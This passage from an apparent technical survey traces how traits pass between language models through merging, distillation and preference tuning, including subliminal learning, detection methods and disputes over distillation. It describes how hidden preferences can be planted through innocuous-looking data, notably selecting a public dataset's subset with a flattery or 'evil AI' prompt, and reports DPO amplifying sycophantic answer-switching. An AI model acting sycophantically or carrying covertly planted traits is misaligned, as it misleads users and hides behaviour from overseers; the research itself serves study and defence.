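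Task arithmetic was the only associative method, but it is not idempotent, because merging F1 with itself adds its task vector twice. It is associative only with a coefficient of 1. With a coefficient of 0.5, merging F1 and F2 first and then F3 would halve the first two task vectors twice and the third only once.

Gillespie traces the failures to three operations: dividing by the number of inputs, projecting onto a sphere, and discarding values below a cutoff. He gives a counterexample for each. For the cutoff, he averages the vectors (10, 1, 0.1), (0.1, 10, 1) and (1, 0.1, 10) two at a time, dropping the smallest entry of each vector before every average. Averaging the first two vectors first gives (3, 2.75, 5), while averaging the last two first gives (5, 3, 2.75). He offers this as an explanation of the pattern, not as a complete theorem about which methods can obey all three laws.

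The counts depend somewhat on the test settings. SLERP passed the commutativity test at the halfway point but fails at any other point, since going 30% of the way from F1 to F2 is not the same as going 30% of the way from F2 to F1. DARE failed partly because Gillespie ran the random methods without fixed seeds, so every run made different random choices. He also repeated the tests on pieces of weight matrices from published fine-tunes of GPT-2-XL and Mistral-7B. The first two counts stayed the same, but three methods passed the associativity test on GPT-2-XL and four on Mistral-7B. He attributes the extra passes to numerical coincidence. One method passed on 128×128 pieces of GPT-2-XL but failed on 512×512 pieces, where the larger errors exceeded his tolerance.

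Suppose someone merges ten models by adding them one at a time, giving the new model and the result so far equal coefficients at each step. The last model contributes half of the final result, and the first two contribute 1/512 each. A flat list of ancestors, such as the base_model field on Hugging Face, would show the ten models as if they were equal parents. A PROV graph can show the difference if it records every intermediate merge as its own entity and includes the coefficients for every step.

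The base model belongs in the record too, because task vectors depend on it. If two models have the values 6 and 4 for some parameter, their changes have opposite signs relative to a base value of 5 but the same sign relative to a base value of 1. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Athena-Brain Technical Report*, ran into this problem while building an eight-billion-parameter model for robots. They wanted to merge several specialists that had started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint with another model that shared only a more distant ancestor. When they used TIES with that ancestor as the base, performance fell severely. They instead used TIES to merge the specialists relative to their own starting checkpoint, then mixed in the other model with a low coefficient. They chose the coefficients based on benchmark results, so the benchmark data influenced the final weights even though no model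 trained on it at that stage.

Gillespie's solution separates the set of contributions from the merge computation. It uses a conflict-free replicated data type, a structure from distributed computing whose copies can change independently on different computers and still end up identical. The first layer records which models people have contributed or withdrawn. Two copies of this record are combined by set union, which satisfies all three laws. The second layer sorts the contributed models by hash, derives a random seed from the hashes, and runs the chosen merging method on the whole set, so two computers with the same set produce the same model. In one test, 100 simulated participants exchanged contributions in 20 random orders, and all computed identical results. The guarantee assumes matching software and arithmetic, and Gillespie ran his experiments on only one type of GPU.

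This design makes deletion simple, since it only requires withdrawing the model and running the merge again. The merging method only has to be repeatable. But the design solves the problem of order by never merging the result of an earlier merge, so it could not have reproduced the two-stage recipe that Li and colleagues used. For methods like SLERP that accept only two models, it works through the sorted list one model at a time. At the halfway setting, this gives half the weight to the model whose hash comes last. Gillespie suggests merging in balanced pairs instead. Also, if a contribution and a withdrawal of the same model happen at the same moment, the contribution stands, which is dangerous if someone withdrew the model because it was poisoned.

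### Recovering a recipe from the weights

If nobody kept the recipe, it may still be possible to work it out. Bin Adil and Aamir built modelDNA, a tool that compares samples of models' weights. It chooses sampling positions using only a weight matrix's role, layer and size, so it reads the same positions in any two models of the same shape. For a model with seven billion parameters, it needs 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes. If a merged model is a weighted sum of its parents, a sample of its weights is the same weighted sum of the parents' samples.

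The tool finds the coefficients by regression, with the constraint that they sum to 1. In the toy example it would look for coefficients of B, F1 and F2 that produce (2.2, 2.6). Without the constraint, 2.8 times B minus 0.2 times F1 fits perfectly, although F2 was a parent. With it, one can subtract B from everything and solve

(1.2, 1.6) = β1(2, 0) + β2(0, 4),

which gives β1 = 0.6 and β2 = 0.4, and leaves a coefficient of 0 for B. A real model supplies far more equations than unknowns, but its candidate parents are so similar that very different mixtures fit almost equally well. Subtracting the base leaves the task vectors, which usually point in very different directions and are therefore much easier to tell apart.

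Bin Adil and Aamir tested this on models whose makers had published the recipes.

| Model | Published recipe | Recovered recipe | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralPipe-7B-slerp | SLERP of two models, with coefficients that vary by layer | Correlation with the published curves of 0.999 for attention layers and 0.970 for the other main layers | Merge |
| Monarch-7B | DARE and TIES, with coefficients 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 | 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291 | Ambiguous |
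| AlphaMonarch-7B | Descends from Monarch-7B | 1.000 for Monarch-7B, about 0 for two decoys | Single parent |

The only visible error in the second NeuralPipe curve was at the first layer, where the two parents are nearly identical and no method could separate their shares.

The tool estimated Monarch's merge coefficients to within 0.011 but did not classify the model as a merge. It bases that classification on how much a mixture of parents reduces the error left by the best single parent. For an exact merge, the mixture removes nearly all of that error, and for a merge that was later fine-tuned, it removes about 40%. But adding an irrelevant second parent can also remove about 25% of the error for an ordinary fine-tuned model, so Bin Adil and Aamir require 30%. Monarch reached only 21.9%, because DARE's random dropping adds noise and two of the three parents were almost indistinguishable.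 A lower threshold would catch this merge but would also misclassify some ordinary fine-tuned models as merges.

The regression needs a list of candidate models, and a bad list produces misleading coefficients. When Bin Adil and Aamir gave it AlphaMonarch's grandparents but not its parent, it assigned one grandparent a coefficient of 0.44. The tool did not classify the result as a merge, but someone who looked only at the coefficients could mistake them for a recipe.

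They also tested whether the tool could identify a single parent, using 15 published models and eight candidate parents. The tool ranked the right parent first for all 13 models they scored. None of the 107 false pairings reached the 0.9 probability needed for a positive verdict; the highest was 0.66. But every false pairing crossed model families, so the benchmark tests whether the tool can tell Mistral from Llama, but not whether it can tell closely related models apart. When two candidates from the same family score almost equally, the tool reports a tie.

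The scoring left out two models for which no verdict was expected. One, SOLAR-10.7B, has 48 layers where its parent has 32, and the tool cannot align them. The other was a compressed copy in a format the tool doesn't unpack. The tool also rejects merges that change the number of layers, and it can't detect distillation, so it would never find the teacher T among P2's ancestors.

Even a perfect recovery of the coefficients doesn't identify the formula used to merge the models. The regression returns 0, 0.6 and 0.4 for M whether its makers used task arithmetic or a weighted average, but leaving out F2 would produce a different model under each formula.

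### A habit that neither parent has

The results so far are only about weights. Suppose a toy model has two weights and shows a habit whenever their product is more than 5.5.

| Model | Weights | Product | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | (1, 1) | 1 | No |
| F1 | (3, 1) | 3 | No |
| F2 | (1, 5) | 5 | No |
| M | (2.2, 2.6) | 5.72 | Yes |
| M without F1 | (1, 2.6) | 2.6 | No |
| M without F2 | (2.2, 1) | 2.2 | No |

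Anyone who tested the parents would clear both of them. The deletion test shows instead that M needs both. With tokens, the product is

(1 + 1.2f1)(1 + 1.6f2) = 1 + 1.2f1 + 1.6f2 + 1.92f1·f2.

Without the last term it would be only 3.8. The habit depends on that joint term, which belongs to neither parent alone. Dividing responsibility for it between F1 and F2 requires another rule.

Whether a merge has the habit depends on the coefficients as well as the parents. If F1's coefficient is c and F2's is 1 − c, the habit appears when c is between about 0.10 and 0.65. A merge with c = 0.7 doesn't have the habit, although its lineage graph is identical to M's.

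These calculations are possible only because the toy example includes a rule for computing behaviour from weights. Nobody has such a rule for the tic. With an exact recipe, P2's makers can rebuild M with or without either parent, but they have to run each version to see what it writes.

Real merges can acquire abilities that no parent had. Crisostomi mentions merging a model that writes code with one that works in Japanese to get a model that can code in Japanese. In a more modest case, Prignano and colleagues averaged three copies and the result outscored all three. The robot model built by Li and colleagues beat its best parent by 4.95 points on an open-ended question benchmark and by 4.85 on a programming benchmark. It lost 1.59 points to the robotics specialist on the robotics tasks and 1.58 on a test of calling software functions. Some of the smaller differences may be noise, since most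 of the general benchmarks were run only once.

*A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (Sigrist and Waldis, 2025) compares five methods of merging an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with a mathematics or coding model from the same family. Most merged models scored between their two parents. SLERP beat both parents on some tasks. TIES, alone or combined with DARE, often did worse than both, although it is designed to reduce conflicts between parents.

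They also trained simple classifiers to read linguistic information, such as word structure and syntax, from each model's last layer. By this measure, merged models often contained more information than either parent, especially the merges with the mathematics model. The models' rankings on this measure correlated only weakly with their rankings by benchmark score. A trait can therefore become easier to detect inside a merged model without becoming more visible in its answers, so P2's makers could not rely only on an internal measurement of the tic.

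### Forecasting the effect of a merge

*Watch Where You Linearize* (Hidekel and Raviv, 2026) forecasts how a merged model will behave before it is built. The forecast uses a derivative, the rate at which a model's outputs change as its weights start to move along another model's task vector.

The toy example shows why the starting point matters. Adding F1's share to the base gives (2.2, 1), with a product of 2.2. Each unit added to the second parameter then raises the product by 2.2, up from 1 at the base model. F2's share is 1.6 units, so the forecast is 2.2 + 3.52 = 5.72, which is exactly right. Using the base model's rate instead gives 3.8, which fails to predict the habit.

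Hidekel and Raviv found the same pattern in image classifiers. They fine-tuned one model separately on six tasks, then added a fraction of one task vector to a model tuned for another task. For each of the 30 pairs, they forecast the effect on the receiving model's predictions.

| Fraction added | Average error of forecast accuracy | Error if one assumes no change | Changed predictions found | Flagged predictions that did change |
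|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.13 points | 0.26 points | 82% | 79% |
| 0.4 | 0.30 points | 0.60 points | 75% | 68% |

At the smaller fraction, only about 1% of predictions changed, which makes finding four fifths of them harder. At the larger fraction, the loss of accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with the forecast, but only 0.12 with the cosine similarity of the two task vectors. Someone who has only the recipe and the task vectors therefore can't easily tell which merges will reduce accuracy.

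Forecasts made from the pretrained base model were nearly unrelated to the actual changes. Hidekel and Raviv traced this mismatch to the start of fine-tuning. Within about twenty steps, the direction in which the outputs responded to another task vector had turned by 45°. It had largely settled by step 50, when the weights had moved only a fifth of their eventual distance. In small trials with language models, forecasts from the base model were still somewhat useful.

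A complete merge moves the weights further, so a single derivative is too crude to predict accuracy well. Across five merging methods, predictions from one derivative were off by 3.5 to 11.8 points on average. Using two derivatives taken along the path to the merge reduced the error to between 1.1 and 3.2 points.

These forecasts require the models themselves and a set of test inputs, which is far more than a provenance record contains, and they cover only the inputs tested. An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so a changed prediction is easy to notice. But to forecast whether a merge will bring out a verbal tic, P2's makers would need prompts that might trigger it and a way to measure it in the model's outputs.

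## Distillation: tracing traits that pass through generated data

Unlike the parents of a merge, the teacher in a distillation contributes no weights, so in the toy pipeline T affects S only through R, the dataset of T's answers. If T passed the verbal tic to S, R must have contained some trace of it, but P2's makers may not be able to find that trace by reading R. Experiments since 2025 show that a student can acquire a trait from data in which neither people nor filters find any sign of it.

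### Training on text and training on probabilities

At each point in an answer, a teacher T assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose T gives "so" 0.6, "thus" 0.3 and "hence" 0.1. A student that trains on T's text gets one sampled token, perhaps "so", while a student that trains on T's full probabilities gets all three numbers.

Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, write the training loss for the second kind as

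(1 − λ)·ℓ_hard(student's output, correct answer) + λ·ℓ_soft(student's output, teacher's output).

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the teacher counts relative to the correct answer. Developers often use the KL divergence for ℓ_soft. It is Σ p log(p/q), where p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. The divergence is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are equal. If the student gives each of the three words a probability of one third, the divergence from T is 0.20.

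Training on text has the same target. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) splits the average loss on a teacher's sampled text into the randomness of the teacher's own output, which the student can't change, and the KL divergence between teacher and student. Text is therefore a noisy sample of the teacher's probabilities, and a large sample can reveal small differences. If T chooses "hence" 2% of the time where another model would choose it 1% of the time, 10,000 such choices contain about 200 uses instead of 100, even though no single answer looks odd.

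A stored copy of R is enough to repeat the distillation only if S trained on text. If S trained on probabilities, its makers also need to store those or keep T. Prignano and colleagues' student was trained to match only the teacher's 32 most likely tokens, so the record should also include that cutoff.

### What to record about a generated dataset

Because the path from S to T runs through R, R has to be an entity in the PROV graph, with a record of everything that shaped it. The earlier graph listed only T and the prompts Q. A fuller record looks like this:

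```
activity(answer)
used(a1; answer, T, -, [prov:role="teacher"])
used(a2; answer, Q, -, [prov:role="prompts"])
used(a3; answer, Z, -, [prov:role="system prompt"])
wasGeneratedBy(a4; R0, answer, -)
activity(filter)
used(f1; filter, R0, -, [prov:role="unfiltered answers"])
used(f2; filter, J, -, [prov:role="judge"])
wasGeneratedBy(f3; R, filter, -)
```

Z is the system prompt, an instruction the teacher receives before every question. It usually doesn't appear in the answers, and the student may never train on it. J is a model that decides which answers to keep. R0, the set of answers before filtering, is worth storing because comparing it with R shows what the filter removed.

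Sampling settings can also change which traits the student picks up. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained students on number sequences from teachers with a favourite animal. A preference for cats passed on most strongly when the teacher always chose its most likely token, while a preference for eagles passed on better at higher temperatures. The random seed for generating the data mattered much more than the seed for training the student.

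A deletion test on T again needs a replacement for T. "S without T" could mean M, which never went through distillation, a student trained on another teacher's answers, or a student trained on answers T gave under a neutral system prompt. The third option shows what Z contributed, but it doesn't remove the influence of T's weights.

### Lineage among post-training datasets

Developers often build generated datasets from earlier ones, so these datasets have long histories. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) used a group of AI agents to reconstruct part of this history. The agents read the documentation, papers and blog posts for a dataset, extracted its sources with supporting evidence, and repeated the process for each source. The system removed any link in which the source was newer than the dataset supposedly made from it, and sent doubtful cases to human reviewers. Starting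 from 83 widely used datasets, it produced a graph of 430 datasets and 971 links.

Mathematics datasets had the longest chains of descent, with an average depth of 2.92. General-purpose datasets averaged 1.05, since their makers mostly gathered material from many sources in parallel.

The graph showed duplicates that the makers probably had not intended. The dataset open-instruct-v1 includes the self_instruct collection twice, once directly and once through the Alpaca dataset, and 46.48% of its examples were redundant. In database provenance notation, an example with the token s that arrives by both routes has the annotation s + s = 2s, where the coefficient is the number of copies. Seventeen of the 83 datasets had redundancy above 1%.

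Test questions spread in the same way. Caco-1.3M contains 1,672 of the 4,406 questions in Omni-MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Its makers did not explicitly include the benchmark, but they used two other datasets that contained questions from it. Li and colleagues found such leaks in 19 datasets. They used the graph to find suspicious paths, then counted the questions by exact text matching. This method misses reworded questions, so the true overlap could be larger.

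The graph relies on documentation, so the agents can't recover a source that a dataset's makers don't mention. If the makers write only that a dataset is "based on" another, the agents may label the link as direct inclusion by default. The graph records distillation as a label on a link between two datasets and has no node for the teacher, so T would be missing from it, as it is from Hugging Face's base_model links.

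### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can inherit a teacher's trait from data that has nothing to do with it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Later papers describe and repeat their basic experiment:

1. A system prompt instructs the teacher to love an animal, such as cats.
2. The teacher continues sequences of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
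4. A student trains on about 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the teacher's system prompt.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, in many different wordings.

Nief and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, as both teacher and student. Before training, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in as much as 50.4% of its answers under Qwen's default system prompt.

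Training on any numbers might change a model's favourite animal, and a comparison with the untrained model can't rule this out. In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore also trained students on data from a teacher with a neutral system prompt, as a control. They extended the experiment to eight further tasks, including listing names or minerals, reasoning about mathematics problems, and summarising news articles. They removed references to the animal with a rule-based filter and a second filter using GPT-4.1. Students still picked up the preference in every task, though not for every animal. With news summaries, a preference for whales transferred almost completely, while a preference for giraffes did not transfer at all.

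In these experiments, the trait-carrying teacher and the neutral one have the same weights. A record that lists the teacher as "Qwen2.5-7B" and omits the system prompt is identical for both, although their students behave differently.

The student's trait may also differ from the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training on each teacher's data changed the probabilities of 30 possible answers, such as 30 colours. In 678 of 900 cases, another answer gained more than the one the teacher preferred. For example, data from a teacher that preferred emerald could raise "green" more than "emerald". They measured gains relative to the original student, so the answer that gained most wasn't necessarily the student's favourite. If T's makers had documented a tic slightly different from P2's, the difference would not be enough to rule out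 T as the source.

### Why a shared starting point matters

The effect is most consistent when teacher and student start from the same model. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem, summarised by Egan and colleagues, that helps explain this. If the two share their base parameters, a single, sufficiently small step of gradient descent on any teacher output, regardless of subject, moves the student towards the teacher in parameter space.

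The toy models show how this can happen. Suppose a model's numerical output is the sum of its two parameters, and the strength of its tic is the first parameter. The teacher, F1 = (3, 1), outputs 4, and the student, B = (1, 1), outputs 2. Gradient descent on the squared error raises both of B's parameters equally until their sum is 4, which gives (2, 2). The student's tic has grown from 1 to 2, although the training data contained only the number 4. The student's distance from F1 has fallen from 2 to about 1.4.

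A student that starts at (0, 4) already outputs 4. Training on the same data leaves it unchanged, and its tic stays at 0.

The theorem covers one small step, while real training takes many larger ones. Moving closer to the teacher also doesn't guarantee that a particular behaviour appears, as the giraffe result shows.

### Does the effect depend on LoRA?

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA, a popular method of fine-tuning. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and adds a small trained correction:

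W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

In this formula, B and A are narrow matrices, and α is a scaling factor. The rank r limits how many independent directions the correction can use. The table shows how often the student mentioned wolves after training under Qwen's default system prompt.

| System prompt during the test | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default, as in training | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 22.0% |
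| None | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.8% | 10.7% |
| One that names ChatGPT | 16.8% | 18.8% | 19.9% | 16.8% | 15.5% |

The effect was strongest at an intermediate rank and nearly vanished when the system prompt changed. It also disappeared with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. Most of the effect for cats and eagles remained when Nief and colleagues applied the trained correction only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, but very little remained when they applied it everywhere except that word.

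Results from Hu and colleagues make the claim about LoRA look too broad. When they trained only the student's embedding matrix, the table that turns tokens into vectors, instead of the usual LoRA corrections, the trait passed on more strongly. It also became stronger when they kept LoRA but added 16 random tokens or emojis to the system prompt during training and testing. Both changes produced the effect in Llama 3 models that had barely shown it before. These results suggest that a student inherits the trait more easily if its training can imitate the effect of a new system prompt.

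LoRA therefore isn't necessary, but these results don't show that the trait survives full fine-tuning. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably when they trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI doesn't disclose the service's training method, so their results don't settle the question either. There is more evidence that the trait's appearance depends on the prompt. Egan and colleagues saw little sign of the trait in students trained on step-by-step reasoning until they added a request for such reasoning to the test questions. P2's makers would therefore need to know which weights the distillation changed, at what rank, and under which system prompt. Without the system prompt, they might test S in a setting where the tic doesn't appear.

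### Recovering a trait from the data or the weights

A dataset can contain enough information to identify the trait even when a reader sees no sign of it. Hu and colleagues showed that, in theory, the prompt that generated the data is the one that makes the original model predict it best. The proof assumes unlimited, unfiltered data, but it suggests a practical way to search for the prompt.

The method first replaces the system prompt with 128 adjustable vectors and tunes them until the original model predicts the data well. It then asks the model to write out its system prompt in words. Because the model often gets this wrong, the method builds the text sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best help the model predict the data. On four sets of number sequences, the recovered prompts named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. Methods that searched directly for words or tokens never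 did.

The search also recovered traits that the student had failed to learn, including in the Llama 3 models. R can therefore contain a trace of T's tic even if S did not acquire it. From a positive result, P2's makers can conclude only that T's answers could have passed on the tic. The search also needs a model that can predict the data, and a single prompt may capture only the most prominent of several traits.

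Egan and colleagues look for the trait in the weights instead. They train the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher and compare the changes. A trait that the teacher puts into all its output should change the weights by a similar amount each time, whereas the changes from learning skills should vary with the task. Dividing the average change in each direction by its variance therefore gives consistent changes a higher score. Suppose three datasets move the weights by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 along one direction and by 2, 6 and 10 along another. The second direction has the larger average change, but its ratio is about 0.56, compared with 150 for the first. The full method also accounts for how changes in different directions vary together.

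They computed this direction from nine datasets and removed it from a model trained on a tenth. In the tasks where they measured performance, some strength of removal suppressed the animal preference without reducing performance. Changing the weights much further along the same direction made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so an investigator could discover the trait without knowing what to look for. All the tests used Qwen2.5-7B with rank-8 LoRA. The method requires several datasets from the same teacher with the same trait, which a good provenance record can identify.

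### What a shared ancestor adds to the evidence

Suppose two companies each train a student on R. One student descends from the same base model as T, and the other from an unrelated one. A content filter gives the same result for both because it examines only R. A lineage record shows that the first student shares a base model with T, and the experiments suggest that this student is more likely to inherit hidden traits.

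P2's makers can check this by listing all ancestors of M and of T and looking for any on both lists. The toy record lists no ancestors for T, but if T's publisher's record shows that T descends from B, the makers have a reason to test S more carefully. They would have the same reason in a pipeline like InfiX AI's, where the student and its teachers share a base.

A shared ancestor doesn't prove that a trait passed on, and its absence doesn't rule this out. Hu and colleagues cite work in which traits crossed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects. They also tested a second route, called logit-linear selection, in which the teacher writes nothing. It starts from an existing preference dataset, in which each prompt x has a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. The teacher scores each pair by how much a system prompt s increases its preference for the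 chosen answer:

[log p(y⁺ | x, s) − log p(y⁻ | x, s)] − [log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)].

Hu and colleagues used a small OLMo 2 model to score preference pairs by how much a system prompt increased the chosen answer's lead over the other answer. If the chosen answer led by 1 without the prompt and by 3 with it, the pair scored 2. They selected 25,000 of 740,000 pairs using a prompt that called for extreme flattery, and made another selection using a prompt that described an evil AI. Preference tuning on the selected pairs strengthened the intended trait in the OLMo 2 model and in four unrelated models, including versions of Llama and Qwen, compared with tuning on random pairs from the same dataset.

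A record of this dataset could truthfully list it as a subset of a well-known public one. In Li and colleagues' graph, it would count as direct inclusion, which looks like the most harmless kind of link. Only the selecting model J and its system prompt distinguish the dataset from a random subset, so the record needs to include both, even if J wrote none of R.

### Identifying an unrecorded teacher

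Comparing weights can't identify an unrecorded teacher, so the evidence has to come from how the student behaves.

Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, tried to identify a teacher from its student's text alone. They distilled five candidate teachers into small GPT-2 students. Neither shared vocabulary nor similar meaning reliably identified the teacher, and the text a teacher could predict best was not always its own student's. They got better results from sentence structure, by training a classifier on the teachers' most common four-word grammatical patterns, such as article, adjective, noun, preposition, and applying it to the students' text.

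Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, improve on this by using an earlier checkpoint of the student as a reference. For each candidate teacher's answers, they calculate

score = (reference's loss) − (student's loss),

where a lower loss means that a model finds the text easier to predict. Suppose that answers from one candidate have a loss of 1.2 under the reference and 0.9 under the student, while answers from another have 0.8 and 0.75. The student finds the second candidate's text easier, but so did its parent. The larger drop, 0.3, points to the first candidate.

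| Method | Access needed | Candidates | Teachers correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wadhwa and colleagues | Text from the student and the candidates | 5 | 51% to 71%, depending on the task |
| Rawat and colleagues, own students | Token probabilities from the student and an earlier checkpoint, text from the candidates | 4 | All 19 |
| Rawat and colleagues, published models | As above | 10 | All 7 |

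The reference made a large difference. Without it, raw likelihoods did not identify any students of two of the three teachers. A record that names S's parent, M, can therefore help to find T even if the record omits T.

The success rates depend on favourable conditions. When Rawat and colleagues distilled a teacher that had followed highly customised instructions, accuracy fell to 50%. It rose to 75% when they gave the candidate teachers examples of the student's writing. For the published models, whose teacher was the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, accuracy fell to zero when they used only the teacher's final answers without its reasoning.

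The table also covers only tests in which the true teacher was on the list. In a harder test, Rawat and colleagues sometimes removed it, and the method had to detect whether any candidate was the teacher. Guessing would be right in about 38 of the 76 cases. The method was right in 63 when it had been calibrated on other students of the same teachers, but in only 46 when the teacher was absent from the calibration data.

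Shi and colleagues address the same problem for image models. Their method needs the student's weights and query access to each candidate teacher. For image classifiers, it generates synthetic images that the student classifies confidently and compares the models' responses to them. For text-to-image models, it compares the images they generate from an empty prompt. They report accuracy 59.6% and 71.2% above the strongest alternative on two sets of classifiers, and 20% above it for text-to-image models.

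Identifying the teacher doesn't show which of the teacher's training examples a trait came from. If a student image model trained only on pictures its teacher generated, its dataset doesn't contain the photographs the teacher trained on. An influence estimate over that dataset can rank the generated pictures, but it can't identify which photographs influenced them.

### Tracing individual sentences

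Even when the teacher is known, P2's makers may want to know whether S acquired the tic from T or already had it from M. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) takes each sentence in the distilled model's answer and compares how likely the teacher, the student before distillation and the student after distillation are to produce it. A sentence's probability is the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities, so long sentences don't score low merely because of their length.

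The probabilities below are invented to show the four categories.

| Teacher | Student before | Student after | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Teacher |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Student |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Boosted by distillation |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Shared |

Liu and colleagues applied this to published reasoning models, including two from DeepSeek, as they solved mathematics and science problems. Teacher sentences were most common near the start of an answer, where the models analysed the question and planned. On average, teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the sentences at each position. In the smaller models, boosted sentences were more common in wrong answers than in right ones, so boosting wasn't always helpful.

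If sentences with the tic fell into the boosted category, that would suggest that M already had a weak version of the tic and distillation strengthened it. But the categories come from comparing probabilities, not from retraining without T's answers, so other training data in a similar style could produce the same pattern. The comparison could also mislead if T's tic came from the system prompt Z, because T without Z might assign those sentences no higher a probability than M does. The method needs access to all three models, and the makers would have to repeat it for the later rounds of preference tuning, in which the model generates some of its own training data.

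### A dispute over who taught whom

Distillation records are now disputed internationally. The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models.

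The teacher model's provider and the student model's developer hold different parts of the record. Rawat and colleagues explain that providers look for distillation mainly in request data, such as patterns of IP addresses. This data can show that someone collected many answers, but not that the answers were used to train a model. The student's developer has the training set but can keep it private.

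Tests on the models themselves have not filled this gap. Rawat and colleagues compared Alibaba's QwQ-32B with candidate teachers and found that the best match was DeepSeek-R1, another Chinese model. For DeepSeek-R1 itself, OpenAI's o1 and an earlier QwQ model both ranked near the top. Rawat and colleagues describe these results as preliminary, since real models may have several teachers and the candidates may have learned from one another. Some closed reasoning models also show users only final answers or short summaries of their reasoning, and the test failed completely when given only final answers.

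## Repeated preference tuning: records when a model helps make its own training data

In the last two steps of the toy pipeline, preference tuning turns S into P1 and then P1 into P2. In each step, the model being trained writes answers, the reward model W scores them, and training uses the scores to update the model, which then writes the next answers. The record therefore has to cover data that did not exist when training began.

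### Two ways to learn from preferences

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on fixed pairs, each with a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ to the same prompt x. The model in training, known as the policy, gives an answer with probability π. The reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before training, gives it with probability π_ref. As Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, explain, DPO implicitly gives each answer a reward of β log(π/π_ref). The loss depends on the difference between the two rewards:

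L = −log σ(β log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)]).

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that the developer sets. Suppose β is 1, and the reference and the policy both start by giving each answer a probability of 0.1. The loss is then 0.69. If training raises the policy's probability for the chosen answer to 0.2 and lowers it for the rejected answer to 0.05, the loss falls to 0.22.

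If the makers start a second round on the same pair with P1 as the new reference, the loss goes back up to 0.69. If they keep S as the reference, the loss stays at 0.22, and the first update pushes the two answers apart only 40% as hard as it would with P1.

In online reinforcement learning, a reward model gives each of the policy's rollouts a score R. In the standard form that Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, describe, training maximises

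R(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

The second term penalises the policy for moving away from the reference. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the policy that would maximise such an objective. In the notation used here, it is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose 1% of S's answers contain the tic, and W scores these answers just high enough to multiply their odds by 10. If training reached the optimum, 9% of P1's answers would contain the tic. A second round with P1 as the reference would raise this to 50%, but a second round with S as the reference would leave it at 9%. A record that lists only P1 and W as inputs to P2 would be the same in both cases.

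### What the record has to name

| Input | Training on fixed pairs | Training on scored rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | S for the first round, P1 for the second | The same |
| Reference model | S or P1 | The same |
| Prompts | Those in the pairs | Those given to the policy |
| Generator | The models that wrote the chosen and rejected answers | Each successive version of the policy |
| Judge | The people or model that ranked the answers | W, with its instructions, base model and training data |

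Blank and colleagues show why the record should name the model that generated the training data. They studied sycophantic agreement, in which a model answers a factual question correctly, then switches to a wrong answer because the user objects. The open model OLMo-3-7B did this in 12% of cases before DPO and 32% afterwards. In half of the training pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. Qwen3-32B is 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3-0.6B.

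Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35%. When the labels were reversed, so that the small model's answers became the chosen ones, the rate was 0.6%. Across 15 combinations of generators, the log ratio of the two generators' rates explained 76% of the variation in the student's rate. Ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen answers produced less than half the increase that DPO did. The model that generates the rejected answers therefore also affects the student's rate, even though DPO trains the student away from that model's text.

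Reading the pairs would not have revealed this. An AI judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of the chosen answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones. For another model, Tülu 3, Blank and colleagues couldn't calculate the generators' average sycophancy because the published data didn't identify which model had written each answer. One extra field naming that model would have made the calculation possible.

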